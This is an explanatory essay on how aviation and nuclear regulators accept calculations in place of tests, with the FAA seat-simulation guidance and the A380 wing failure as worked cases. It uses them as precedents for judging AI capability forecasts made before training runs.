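# Aircraft certification by analysis and reactor licensing as precedents for AI capability forecasts

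## What it means for a regulator to accept a prediction

Certification by analysis means using calculation or computer simulation, instead of a physical test, to show that an aircraft or part of one meets a safety rule. Nuclear regulators go further in one respect by letting companies start building reactors based on calculations about plants that exist only as designs. Physical testing remains the norm in both industries, and a company that wants to rely on a prediction usually has to justify doing so.

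AI developers now make related predictions when they estimate, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Some laws and company policies already attach duties to these estimates. This raises the question of when a regulator may act on a predictive model's output without testing the finished product, which aviation and nuclear engineers have worked on for decades.

### What the prediction is for

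Accepting a prediction can mean different things, depending on how the regulator uses it. The mildest use is choosing which test to run. *Simulation Supporting Certification*, an essay from the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS, gives the example of a bus manufacturer that simulates how load spreads from the seats into the chassis, finds the worst-affected anchorage, and tests that one instead of all of them. If the simulation is wrong, the manufacturer tests the wrong anchorage, but it has still tested real hardware, and the result may show that the model was off. The US Federal Aviation Administration takes the same approach to crash protection in aircraft. Its *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018) lets a seat maker compute the worst case but requires a final test of it.

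A prediction's accuracy matters more when the prediction replaces the test. An automotive regulator told NAFEMS that ray tracing, which computes lines of sight through a digital car, is an acceptable way to check the view in the rear-view mirror, so nobody has to position a dummy and a camera. That case is easy because the method is mature and the inputs vary little, but truck cabs are harder. Under UN Regulation 29, a manufacturer can skip certain strength tests by showing by calculation, to the satisfaction of the inspecting technical service, that the cab would not crumple into the space the occupants need to survive. If the calculation is wrong, there is no measurement of the cab to reveal the mistake, which may first be discovered in an accident.

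The usual motive for simulation is to save time and money, but some questions have no practicable test. NAFEMS cites a RAND Corporation estimate for self-driving cars. A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive around the clock for 12.5 years to demonstrate a death rate below that of American human drivers (about 1.09 per 100 million miles), so getting an answer sooner requires some simulation.

A regulator relies most heavily on a prediction when it gives permission to build. In May 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed among its results of the past year a construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant, the first for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. Nobody could have tested the plant beforehand because it had not been built yet.

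The NRC can grant a construction permit before every safety question about a reactor is settled. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.35, which FindLaw reproduces, an applicant may leave out technical information that can reasonably wait for the final safety analysis report. Some safety features may still need research, provided that the applicant describes them and commits to a programme to resolve the open questions. The NRC must then find "reasonable assurance" that the programme will resolve the safety questions by the latest date stated for the end of construction, and that the company can build and run the plant at its site without undue risk to the public. Part 53, the NRC's new set of licensing rules, keeps nearly the same wording, according to the May 2026 copy on CustomsMobile. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing rules to remove what its chairman called "unnecessary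 conservatism", so the details may change.

A regulator can reduce the risk of accepting a prediction by permitting construction without yet permitting operation. The U.S. Supreme Court (1961) upheld a permit that allowed a company to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit, but not to run it. An operating licence would depend on a final report showing that the finished design gave reasonable assurance of public safety. By then the company has already spent the money to build the plant, which makes a refusal painful. Federal law (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2235*) also provides for a combined licence to construct and operate. For that, the NRC must find, in advance, reasonable assurance that the company will build the plant and that the plant will operate as the licence requires.

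### Checking the model

Engineers break the question "how good is this model?" into several smaller ones. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) illustrates them with a bowling ball. Someone wants to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 metres but has only a 60-metre tower. The model assumes a constant acceleration $g$ and ignores the air, so the time to fall from height $h$ is $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$.

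Verification checks that the computer solves this equation correctly. For the ball, anyone can work out the answer by hand. With $g$ at 9.81 metres per second squared, a fall of 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds, so a program that prints 5.4 has a bug. Passing this check does not show that the equation describes how real balls fall. Verification is much harder for a simulation of a wing or a reactor, because nobody has the exact solution to compare with. The National Research Council points out that even a long run of successful trials cannot prove a large code free of errors.

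Validation compares a model's predictions with measurements. Suppose $g$ is known only to lie between 8 and 12 m/s². The predicted time for a ball to fall 100 metres then ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. Experimenters narrow the range for $g$ by timing drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, with a typical error of a tenth of a second. This fitting step is called calibration, and it doesn't validate the model. To do that, the experimenters use the fitted model to predict the time for a 60-metre drop before they release the ball, then compare the prediction with the measured time. In the Council's example, the two agree well.

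If they had also used the 60-metre drop to fit $g$, the agreement would have meant much less. The FAA makes the same distinction for aircraft seats. It treats adjusting a model until it matches the test data as calibration, which gives no confidence about conditions that nobody has tested. The distinction is easy to forget because a calibrated model and a validated one can produce equally good-looking graphs.

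Uncertainty quantification puts a range around the answer and identifies the sources of that range. For the ball, these are stopwatch error, remaining uncertainty about $g$, any numerical error in the program, and whatever physics the model leaves out. The Council's range for the 100-metre drop covers the stopwatch and $g$ but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong, and the Council concedes that confidence in the 100-metre figure "remains hard to quantify in any formal manner". Without air resistance, a ball dropped from 60 metres lands at about 34 metres per second and one dropped from 100 metres at about 44. Air resistance grows with speed, so it matters more in the higher drop. It has little effect on a heavy bowling ball at the speeds in the experiment, but it would noticeably slow a basketball.

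The same probability of failure can also describe two different situations. The National Research Council imagines a stockpile of weapons, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the cause is sloppy manufacture, about a tenth of them will fail, but if the cause is a 10 percent chance that the science behind the design is wrong, either all of them will work or none will. A regulator who approves a design has to worry about the second case, because an error in the model behind the design affects every unit built.

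Predicting the 100-metre drop is extrapolation, because the new case lies outside the conditions of the measurements. Predicting a drop from 35 metres would be interpolation, so we can reasonably expect errors of about the size already seen. The National Research Council doubts that a clear line between the two exists for serious engineering problems, so regulators may not be able to simply allow interpolation and forbid extrapolation. A model with dozens of inputs has so many possible combinations that almost any new case falls outside the few that somebody has measured. The validated range of such a model, meaning the designs and conditions for which measurements support it, therefore depends partly on judgement about which differences are important.

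That judgement depends on the use. The falling-ball model works well for a bowling ball but poorly for a basketball, and it is accurate enough for an answer to the nearest half second but perhaps not to the nearest hundredth. A model can also be accurate for one output and inaccurate for another. A simulation may predict the average stress in a component accurately but miss the peak stress, which is where a crack would start. The FAA says that tests of a four-legged aircraft seat do not validate a model of a three-legged one, and that checking a model against a forward crash provides no evidence of its accuracy for a vertical one. A claim that a model is validated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use.

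### Regulation, guidance and approval

However good a company's model is, its right to rely on the model depends first on a binding regulation. For seats on large aircraft, that regulation is 14 CFR 25.562(b), which the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012) quotes. A seat must either pass dynamic tests or have the support of "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat". A manufacturer may therefore use analysis instead of testing a seat only if a similar seat has been physically tested. A regulation can also set the limit that a predicted value must stay under, as US reactor rules do for the calculated core temperature in an accident.

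The regulation does not specify what makes an analysis "rational" or a seat "similar", so the FAA addresses this in guidance. Its advisory circular on seats sets out one acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means", and lacks the force of law, so an applicant may propose a different method. If the FAA concludes that a company could follow the circular and still break the regulation, it can require more evidence or a changed design. An applicant who follows the guidance can therefore strongly expect acceptance but is not guaranteed it. Guidance is also easier to revise than a regulation. The FAA signed the first seat circular in 2003 and replaced it in 2018, and the version it now lists as active, *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2024), dates from 29 November 2024.

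The FAA can also approve one applicant's method. The applicant and the agency negotiate a certification plan, which covers where the company will use a model, for what purpose, and how closely the model must match which measurements. They are supposed to agree on the required match before the work begins, which makes it harder to choose a lenient tolerance after seeing the results. In *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis*, a talk he gave as the FAA's chief adviser on crash dynamics, Pellettiere (2012) noted that an applicant is entitled to a document from the agency confirming that its model is valid for the intended use. The document can list the software versions, the hardware and the model's limitations. It does not help a competitor with a different model.

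Regulators often make these decisions by reading documents. NAFEMS describes how the US Food and Drug Administration accepts computer models as evidence about medical devices, alongside animal studies, bench tests and clinical trials. Its staff do not run the models and depend heavily on what the applicant chooses to report, so the agency has had to issue guidance on what a modelling report should contain.

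### Forecasts made before an AI training run

Unlike an engineer's model, an AI model is the product itself. It is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. In the main phase, pre-training, the developer's machines process an enormous amount of text and gradually adjust the numbers so that the model better predicts the next piece of text. Later phases shape how the model behaves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a system pre-trained on web text with $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, then trained further on human feedback. Developers track the prediction error, or loss, which tends to fall in a regular way as they use more computation. A scaling law is a curve fitted to that pattern, and one common form is $L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the loss,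 $C$ the amount of computation, and $E$ a floor that extra computation never removes. The developer estimates $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ from a series of small models, which correspond to the drops from 10 to 50 metres. The fitted curve then gives a predicted loss for a much larger model, which corresponds to the drop from the unbuilt tower, before the developer pays to train it. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 percent.

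Accepting a capability forecast before a training run is more like licensing a reactor than replacing an aircraft test with analysis. A seat maker that replaces a crash test with a simulation can point to a similar seat that has been tested, and an authority with doubts can still order the test. Before a training run, only smaller or older models can be tested, the expensive step still lies ahead, and some safety questions have to wait for the finished system, much as they do under a construction permit. Buhl and colleagues write mainly about decisions to release a system, but they note that a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, could also inform the decision to begin a training run. The comparison with reactors is limited, though. According to the National Research Council, models built on physical laws often give a strong basis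 for extrapolation. A scaling law is a fit to past results, with much less theory behind it. It also predicts loss, while an authority would want to know whether the finished model could, for example, help a novice break into a computer network. A method that predicts loss well may or may not predict such capabilities well.

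## Crash simulation of aircraft seats in place of sled tests

To crash-test an aircraft seat, engineers bolt it to a sled, strap in an instrumented dummy and put the sled through a short, violent change of speed. Simulation can replace some of these tests, but engineers still have to test a new kind of seat on the sled.

### The rule and its history

The US rule for seats on large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.562, describes two crashes. In the first, which is mostly vertical, the aircraft points 30 degrees downward and loses at least 35 feet per second of downward speed, and the deceleration at the floor peaks at 14g or more. The second is a forward crash with a speed change of at least 44 feet per second (30 miles per hour) and a peak deceleration of at least 16g. For the second crash, the laboratory turns the seat 10 degrees to one side. If the seat attaches to floor rails, the laboratory also sets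 the rails at least 10 degrees out of line with each other, as a buckled floor might.

Most of the limits concern the 170-pound dummy. The compression between its pelvis and lower spine may not exceed 1,500 pounds, and the load along each thigh bone may not exceed 2,250 pounds. Where its head can strike something, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a score computed from the head's deceleration, may not exceed 1,000. The seat must stay attached to the floor and may not bend enough to slow an evacuation.

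European law also allows either sled tests or "rational analysis". *CS 25.561 General*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), also lists the June 2018 version of the FAA's guidance as an acceptable means of compliance, so a seat maker can use one method on both sides of the Atlantic. The British CAA's *CS 26.60 Emergency landing* has nearly the same wording, as does the US rule for large helicopters in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). The rule for small aeroplanes in eCFR's *Title 14* has become more general and now requires the aircraft to protect each occupant from injuries that would prevent escape.

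The rules allowed analysis in principle long before manufacturers had a recognised way to use it. A 1984 conference on small-aircraft safety led to a proposed crash rule for small aeroplanes in December 1986. According to the FAA, the preamble to that proposal said there was not yet enough data for numerical analysis to replace a test, but the rule was worded flexibly to allow analysis once the techniques were good enough. The rule for large aircraft followed in May 1988. The FAA accepted one small use of analysis in 1996, when it let manufacturers skip recording thigh loads if they could show compliance by comparison with earlier tests. Extensive testing had shown that seats stayed within the thigh-load limit.

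The FAA did not issue a circular on simulating the whole crash until May 2003. The method came from AGATE, a consortium of companies, universities, research institutes and government bodies. Pellettiere (2012), in *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Aircraft Seat Certification*, told a workshop that industry had also lobbied Congress, which then ordered the FAA to work with manufacturers on cutting the cost of seat certification. The 2003 circular was one of the results. AC 20-146A replaced it in 2018. The FAA describes the November 2024 amendment, Change 1, as mostly clarification and editing, plus a change in how manufacturers may use one type of dummy.

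### From the computer code to the report

AC 20-146A starts with the crash software, which divides the seat into many small elements and calculates how each one moves and deforms over a long series of tiny time steps. The seat maker or its software supplier should verify that the program solves its equations correctly on the kind of computer system the seat maker uses. The FAA's own worked example, which uses a commercial program called MADYMO to simulate a dummy in a front-row seat facing a padded bulkhead, follows this guidance fairly loosely. The developer had no formal statement of verification available, so the user simply attested that the code was acceptable for the purpose.

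The next step is to check convergence, meaning that the answer stops changing as the time steps and elements get smaller. The calculation can become unstable unless the time step is shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, which is $\Delta t = L/c$ for an element of length $L$ in a material where sound travels at speed $c$. *ARP5765* (Bhonge, 2012) gives this limit as about a millionth of a second for a 5-millimetre element, so simulating a fifth of a second of crash takes about 200,000 steps.

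A single tiny element can therefore slow down the whole simulation. Engineers sometimes add artificial mass to the smallest elements, which slows sound in them and permits a longer time step. The FAA recommends keeping the added mass within 5 percent for critical components and 10 percent for the rest. To check the element size, engineers repeat the calculation with progressively finer meshes until the result barely changes. The FAA concedes that calculating the remaining error exactly is still a research problem, and asks only that the error be small compared with the mismatch it allows between simulation and test.

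For that comparison the company needs a sled test of a baseline seat, which represents a whole family. A seat family is a group of seats built from equivalent components along the path that carries the crash load to the floor. Members might differ in leg spacing or rivet location. In 2003 the FAA defined the baseline as the first seat in the family that the company designed and made. Today it is typically the seat that the company chose to test because it is the most critical. This seems like a better choice, since a pass by the seat most likely to fail is better evidence about the rest of the family than a pass by whichever seat came first. The FAA also does not accept a model validated against another validated model. Otherwise, a company could move away from the tested seat through a series of simulations, each close to the last, while errors built up.

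The suggested tolerance is 10 percent for most quantities, including the peak loads on the floor and in the belts, spine and thighs, the deformation of critical parts, and the speed at which the head strikes. The computed HIC should fall within 100 units of the measured one. The company and the FAA can agree on different figures, provided they do so before the programme starts.

Matching the peak is not enough. In one of the FAA's illustrations, the simulated peak load differs from the measured one by only 0.3 percent, yet the two curves plainly describe different events. The circular therefore adds a measure of how well the whole curves agree. Let $m(t)$ be the measured curve and $c(t)$ the computed one, and let $I_{mm}$, $I_{cc}$ and $I_{mc}$ be the averages over time of $m^2$, $c^2$ and $mc$. Then

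$$M = \sqrt{\frac{I_{cc}}{I_{mm}}} - 1, \qquad P = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{I_{mc}}{\sqrt{I_{mm}I_{cc}}}, \qquad C = \sqrt{M^2 + P^2}.$$

$M$ is the error in overall size and $P$ is the error in timing. A computed curve with the right shape that is 10 percent too high throughout has $M = 0.1$, $P = 0$ and a combined error $C$ of 10 percent, the most the FAA suggests allowing. In the misleading illustration, $C$ is 60.4 percent. The formula comes from Sprague and Geers. It was one of four approaches that FAA-sponsored researchers were comparing when Olivares (2007) reported on their work in *Certification by Analysis*.

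The company also has to model the dummy, and a poor virtual dummy would spoil the result even if the virtual seat were good. Seat makers, aircraft manufacturers, software companies and the American and European regulators wrote an industry standard for this, ARP 5765. The first edition, SAE International's *Analytical Methods for Aircraft Seat Design and Evaluation* (2012), had specifications for virtual dummies, but its section on validating a complete seat was "held in reserve". SAE International's 2015 edition added that section, twelve years after the FAA first invited companies to use the method. SAE International's 2021 edition describes the standard as a way to assess the credibility of seat models.

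In the FAA's worked example, the virtual dummy is older than the relevant edition of the standard. When the user compared it with the standard's data, its head followed the measured path acceptably for up to 30 inches of forward travel. The FAA accepts the dummy on condition that its head does not travel far. The agency could set that limit only because someone had looked for where the dummy's motion stopped matching the data.

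A company whose model misses one of the tolerances may still be allowed to use it. The company can argue that the deviation doesn't affect the result that matters, or that it lies within the scatter of the test measurements. The FAA tells its engineers to ask for an explanation supported by data, and warns them against letting the applicant "rationalize the differences". Much therefore depends on the judgement of the engineer handling the application. The engineer can't always settle the matter by requiring errors to be on the safe side. For example, a model that overestimates the load in a shoulder belt errs on the safe side for the belt, but it may hold the dummy back too firmly and so underestimate how far the head moves.

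The company then writes a validation and analysis report, which has to state what the model is for, which parts it leaves out and why, and where the material data came from. If the simulation will replace a test, the FAA expects the company to use deliberately low strengths for the materials that carry the load, although typical strengths are acceptable during validation. The report also records the processor type, the operating system and the exact software version. The company should run the certification calculations on the same set-up it used for validation, and validate again if the set-up changes, because a software update alone could change the results.

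### The head injury limit

HIC depends on how hard the head decelerates and for how long. With $a(t)$ the head's acceleration in units of gravity and time in seconds, it is

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\;(t_2 - t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}.$$

The calculation uses the stretch of the impact that gives the highest score. Because of the exponent, doubling the average acceleration raises the score more than fivefold, while doubling the duration only doubles it.

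In the FAA's bulkhead example, the dummy's head acceleration averaged 65.3g over 20 milliseconds in the sled test, giving a HIC of about 700. The simulation spread the impact over a longer time, averaging 57.2g over 25 milliseconds, and gave a HIC of about 650. The 50-unit difference is within the tolerance. The simulation's peak acceleration was slightly higher than the measured one (83.8g against 82.3g), so the model would have looked conservative on peak acceleration alone, even though it underestimated the injury score.

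The 650 is comfortably below the legal limit of 1,000, but how close to the limit could a prediction come before the FAA should worry? Two tests of the same seat will usually give different scores, and the FAA takes the typical spread to be plus or minus 200. It treats that whole 400-unit range as six standard deviations of a normal distribution, which makes one standard deviation about 67. To have 95 percent confidence that the true value is under 1,000, the measured or predicted one should be no higher than

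$$1000 - 1.645 \times 67 \approx 890.$$

The FAA recommends this ceiling for both the baseline tests companies use in validation and the predictions they later rely on. The same reasoning, applied to spine load with a spread of plus or minus 125 pounds, lowers the working limit from 1,500 pounds to 1,430.

The ceiling of 890 allows for scatter in the tests but not for a model that tends to predict too low. When the dummy is a Hybrid II, the older of the two types in use, a separate deduction accounts for this. If the model's prediction was 50 units below the baseline test result, the company may rely on the model only for predictions up to 840. If the prediction was too high, the ceiling stays at 890. The deduction requires only a past prediction and its outcome, so a regulator could in principle apply it to other forecasts, including forecasts of AI capability.

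The circular does not apply this deduction to the FAA Hybrid III, a dummy with its lower spine modified for aircraft seat tests. Suppose a model's prediction was 100 units too low for the baseline seat, the most the tolerance allows, and would be equally low for the modified seat. With the deduction, the highest acceptable prediction is 790, so real tests would centre on 890 and about 5 percent would exceed the limit. Without the deduction, the company could rely on a prediction of 890, so real tests would centre on 990 and about 44 percent would exceed the limit. The FAA gives no reason in the circular for treating the two dummies differently, and the arithmetic doesn't explain it.

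The 890 ceiling is also uncertain, because it assumes that the range of plus or minus 200 spans six standard deviations. That is reasonable if the range covers practically every result. If it covers only about 95 percent of them, the standard deviation is closer to 100 and the ceiling drops to about 835. The FAA presents the range as typical and doesn't derive it. The programme that Olivares described set out to measure scatter, with 21 sled runs carrying a dummy, but it ran most set-ups only twice, which can show that results vary but gives a poor estimate of how much.

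Scatter affects the deduction too. A baseline test can easily come out 70 units below that seat's average, since that is about one standard deviation. A model that runs 70 units low will then appear to match the test perfectly, and the FAA will deduct nothing. A second baseline test would help to catch this, but the simulation is meant to save the cost of testing.

### Changes that still need a test

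A company may use simulation in place of a test only for changes to a seat that has already passed, or to how that seat is installed in the cabin. For example, simulation is well suited to a seat that the company tested facing a rigid structure and now wants to install facing a softer one, with the head striking at the same speed. If a change in the cabin would make the head strike much faster, the FAA says it will probably want a new test.

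The FAA limits how much a redesign may reduce the margin of safety of each structural part of the seat. The margin is the part's strength divided by the load on it, minus one, so a part that can carry 1.4 times its load has a margin of 0.4. If a critical part of the baseline seat has that margin, a redesign may reduce it by at most a quarter, to 0.3. A part with a margin between 0.5 and 1.0 may lose up to half of it, and one that starts at 1.0 or more should keep at least 0.5. These limits bound the validated range along at least one dimension, so the company can calculate whether its redesign is similar enough to the baseline seat, which is otherwise a matter for negotiation.

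The FAA is stricter about the attachments to the floor. Moving them is usually fine, but a significant change in their material or in how they pass the load to the floor requires a new series of sled tests, as do significant changes to other joints and fittings. The FAA therefore requires tests where the models are weakest and a mistake is most likely to matter. Joints are hard to simulate because the parts can shift against each other and the load can take several routes through them. Bhonge notes that most failures in structural sled tests occur at bolted or screwed joints, and that the traditional way of modelling a bolt leaves out both its tightening and the pressure where it bears on the surrounding metal.

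A more general difficulty is predicting failure, because a baseline seat is by definition one that passed its certification tests. A model compared only with those tests has never been checked against a seat that failed, and the FAA says this gives little confidence that it can predict failure. A company that needs to know when a part will break has to break some, and the FAA suggests starting with many cheap tests of material samples and working up to fewer tests of larger components. A test in which a seat fails can be the most useful evidence for the model, even though it is bad news for the design.

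Even sled tests can give conflicting results. *Los Angeles ACO Experience* (Farina, 2012), an account from one of the FAA's certification offices, describes a seat that passed an earlier test and then failed the official test, which the FAA witnessed. Farina asked his audience whether the model could have predicted the failure. A model that always gives the same result for the same inputs would have been wrong about one of the two tests. Running it many times with slightly different inputs might have shown that the seat was close to failing, and Olivares had listed that kind of analysis among the field's future needs.

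### How much seat makers used it

As of August 2012, nine years after the first circular, the Los Angeles office had little to report. According to Farina, two seat companies had "tested the waters" in the previous two years. They hoped to shorten development and run fewer of the costly tests that come before certification. But both mostly made variations on existing seats and could deliver a new configuration in as little as three months. Building computer models of their existing seats would have taken a long time, and they didn't want to hire a team to do it.

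A lack of validation data was another obstacle. Established manufacturers had years of sled tests on file, but the interest in simulation came mainly from newer companies, which had fewer. The old tests also may not have recorded enough measurements to check a detailed model. The government office's own engineers were also not familiar with the FAA's circular or the industry standard.

Other participants at the workshop where Farina spoke made similar points. According to Pellettiere's summary of the discussion, modelling could take up to six months, twice as long as some companies needed to get from design to product. Participants found the guidance confusing, short of examples and too conservative, citing a HIC of 700, well below the 890 that the FAA now recommends. One participant asked why anyone would bother with a model if they were going to test anyway. That was a fair question for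 a company that could already pass its sled tests and would need at least one of them to validate the model. Participants saw more promise in using models to predict head injuries and to assess modifications to a seat that the company could no longer retest.

Some of the obstacles have since shrunk. The 2018 circular includes worked examples, and the standard has had its section on validating complete seats since 2015. Because EASA accepts the circular, a company can also spread the cost of a model over more than one market. These changes don't show how many seats have been approved without a sled test, and the economic objection from 2012 would still apply to any company that can design and test a new variant faster than it can model one.

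## Aircraft strength calculations and the full-scale test that checks them

Manufacturers of large aircraft calculate how much load a wing can take, and for a new design they usually then bend a real wing on the ground to check the calculation. Airbus did this with the A380 in February 2006, and the wing broke about 3 percent short of the required load. Airbus made a small repair, which it justified largely by calculation, and the aircraft was carrying passengers by October 2007.

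### Limit load and ultimate load

Limit load is the highest load engineers expect an aircraft to meet in service, for example in a violent gust. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, normally 1.5. If the worst expected gust pushed a wing upward with a force of 100 tonnes, the wing would have to withstand 150. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 25.301* (2024) and EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* define the two terms identically. Under 14 CFR 25.305 and its European counterpart, the structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it may bend permanently but must not fail, and the European text requires it to hold for at least three seconds.

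A manufacturer has to show this for every critical loading condition. Under 14 CFR 25.307, *Proof of structure* (as of February 2026), it may rely on structural analysis only for the kind of structure "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". For any other structure, it must run tests up to loads high enough to verify the structure's behavior at the levels in 25.305.

The regulation does not require companies to test a wing until it breaks. Until 2014, the US version let the FAA demand ultimate-load tests where limit-load tests might be inadequate, according to an older copy of the Code of Federal Regulations. The agency then adopted the European wording. The FAA explained in its proposal for the change that a "sufficient" test could in some cases stop below ultimate load. How far a company must take its tests therefore depends largely on guidance and negotiation, as it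 does for seats. The US guidance is the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), which closely follows a text that EASA issued in 2005.

The claim that a wing is strong enough rests on two calculations, the first of how hard the air pushes on each part of the wing and the second of what those loads do to the structure. A ground test checks only the second, because engineers use the calculated loads to decide how hard to pull on the wing. To check the first, EASA generally expects the maker of a new type to measure loads in flight. The pilots need not go much beyond 80 percent of limit load, so the maker has to rely on the model for higher loads. Gust loads are harder to check because nobody can produce a gust of a chosen strength. If the model underpredicts the loads, EASA wants the company to find the cause instead of applying a blanket correction factor. The FAA's deduction for head injury scores,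 by contrast, corrects for a seat model's error whatever its cause.

### From material samples to a whole airframe

Engineers build up the evidence for a strength calculation in stages. *The assessment of Smarter Testing for credibility and maturity* (Harris, 2019) shows Airbus's version as a six-level pyramid. The bottom level consists of tests on coupons, small samples of metal or composite that a laboratory loads until they break to measure the material strengths used in the model. Engineers next test features such as joints and holes, where stress concentrates in ways that a model of a whole wing may be too coarse to capture. Tests of panels and larger sub-components, such as a wing rib or a section of spar, then show whether several parts share a load as the engineers calculated.

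Tests at the top level, on large components and the complete aircraft, can reveal a kind of error that lower-level tests can't. Suppose a model has the right strength for every panel but underestimates the load on one of them. Each panel would match its own test, but the wing could still break at a lower load than predicted. The FAA therefore considers finite element models, which divide a structure into small elements much as a seat model does, reliable for complex modern aircraft only after full-scale tests have validated them.

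Most of the proof that an aircraft structure is strong enough comes from calculation. The FAA considers it impractical in most cases to show compliance by testing alone, because there are so many critical loading conditions. An ultimate-load test also often leaves the structure permanently bent, so a manufacturer with one test airframe has to choose its load cases carefully. It can combine several cases into one artificial load that is critical for different parts of the structure at once. Tests at limit load do less damage, so engineers can run more of them and use the measured strains to check how the model distributes the load. They then use the model to cover the conditions they don't test.

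The amount of testing also depends on how new the design is. For a new kind of structure, the FAA typically expects tests to both limit and ultimate load. If a manufacturer makes an existing aircraft heavier and thickens some parts to match, but keeps much the same materials and layout, the original tests may be enough. If it changes the rib spacing, it may need some new tests. Similarly, tests of one seat can serve as evidence for a family of similar seats, although the wing guidance sets no numerical limit on how far a redesign may go.

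A company can also skip the analysis and rely on tests alone, but the specimen in a single test may be made of unusually strong material. To allow for this, the manufacturer must raise the test load where a part is the only path for a flight load. The FAA accepts a factor of 1.15 for metals, which raises the requirement from 1.5 to 1.725 times limit load. Structures with several load paths are exempt.

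### The A380 wing test

Before the test, Airbus had calculated from its model that the A380's wing was almost exactly as strong as required. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes the company's head of engineering, Alain Garcia, as saying that the calculations had shown "no margin at ultimate load", which he attributed to a weight-saving programme.

Aiming for zero margin is risky even with an excellent model. If the model is as likely to be slightly high as slightly low, the wing has about an even chance of failing the test. If the errors of such models had a standard deviation of 3 percent, Airbus would have needed a predicted margin of about 5 percent to be 95 percent sure of passing, by the same arithmetic as the FAA's ceiling for head injury scores. The risk may still have been reasonable, because Airbus knew it would test the wing and could add metal afterwards. Without the test,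 the decision would have been much harder to defend.

Engineers first tested the airframe at limit load, and Airbus said those trials had gone "very well". In one of them, Flight International reported, engineers held the load for about 45 minutes while they checked the spoilers and ailerons. The wing broke in Toulouse on Tuesday 14 February 2006 as engineers increased the load towards ultimate load, according to AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that both wings cracked at the same moment, between the engines, when the wingtips were more than 24 feet above their normal position. Garcia put the load at between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load. AVweb's *Airbus Says A380 Wing Failure No Big Deal* gives 1.45, which is 3.3 percent short of 1.5.

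AINonline also described the model as accurate enough to estimate the point of failure within 3 percent. That is good engineering; a seat model may miss a measured load by three times as much and still be acceptable. But the model overestimated the wing's strength, and there was no margin to absorb the error. The limit-load trials had not exposed the problem because the wing passed them and broke only at nearly one and a half times that load. The wing would still have carried every load that Airbus expected in service, but with less reserve than the law required.

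Garcia at first said that production aircraft would need "essentially no modifications", but within months Airbus was strengthening them. Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that workers had begun fitting an interim reinforcement to wings already built, including those of the first A380 for Singapore Airlines, while engineers redesigned the parts for later aircraft. The reinforcement consisted of strips on some of the stringers, the stiffeners that run along the wing. It added 30 kilograms, 16 for the strips and 14 for the bolts, according to a magazine report reproduced in the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*.

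Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority shareholder EADS, told reporters that the destructive wing test "will not be redone" because the company had enough evidence that the wing was good, Flight International reported. A later mailing-list discussion, *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, confirms that Airbus strengthened the structure and never repeated the test. The guidance allows this. EASA expects a company to investigate a failure below ultimate load, but whether more testing is needed depends on how well the company understands the failure and how far the test can validate the analysis.

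Airbus's evidence was mainly the broken wing and a corrected model. The test airframe had the first set of wings built, and the company had since refined the design. AlexL (2006), in the forum thread *A380 Wing Comes Off*, quotes Airbus as saying it would use "this calibration of the FEM" (the finite element model) to prove that production wings were strong enough. The account of EASA's view comes from the applicant. An Airbus wing engineer told Kingsley-Jones that the agency had been through the findings and "has approved our approach", with formal approval of the changes to follow in the certification documents.

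According to PBL (2007), in the forum thread *The A380 wing*, Airbus required the redesigned wing to reach at least 1.5 plus the model's known error in the calculation, and the authorities accepted the result as equivalent to a wing test. With an error of 0.05, the target would have been about 1.55. The method would be sensible, but a forum post is weak evidence that Airbus used it.

"Calibration" was the right word for what Airbus described, because the engineers had adjusted the model to fit the broken wing and could no longer use that wing to validate it. No part of the wing had carried more than about 1.45 times limit load in this test, so the last few percent of the required load rested on calculation for the whole wing, including the parts that had not broken. Reinforcing the weakest place can also move the failure to the next weakest. But the repaired wing was very similar to the broken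 one, the gap was small, and the engineers knew where the failure had occurred. The argument for accepting the wing looks fairly strong to me only because all three were true.

 

Another participant in the same thread asked why Airbus had to break the first wing if it did not have to break a second. Until the first wing was broken in February 2006, nobody knew whether the model was wrong by 3 percent or by 15, or where the wing would fail. Knowing both made a small correction easier to justify.

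Airbus's next large airliner, the A350, passed its ultimate-load wing test in December 2013. AviTrader's *A350 XWB passes ultimate load wing test* reports that the wingtips bent by more than five metres and that engineers compared readings from over ten thousand measurement channels with their models. This comparison tested the models' predictions of how the wing deforms. But because the wing survived 1.5 times limit load, the test did not show the load at which it would break. The A380 test was more informative on that question because its wing failed.

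### What a validated analysis can add

Patrick Safarian, a fatigue specialist at the FAA, argued for more use of simulation at an engineering conference in 2018. He believed that engineers can learn "a lot more" from a well-validated analysis than from a test, according to Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE*. A test gives the result for one specimen under one load, while engineers can run a validated model for thousands of loads and see the stress where no sensor would fit. They can also change the thickness of a part and rerun the model the same afternoon.

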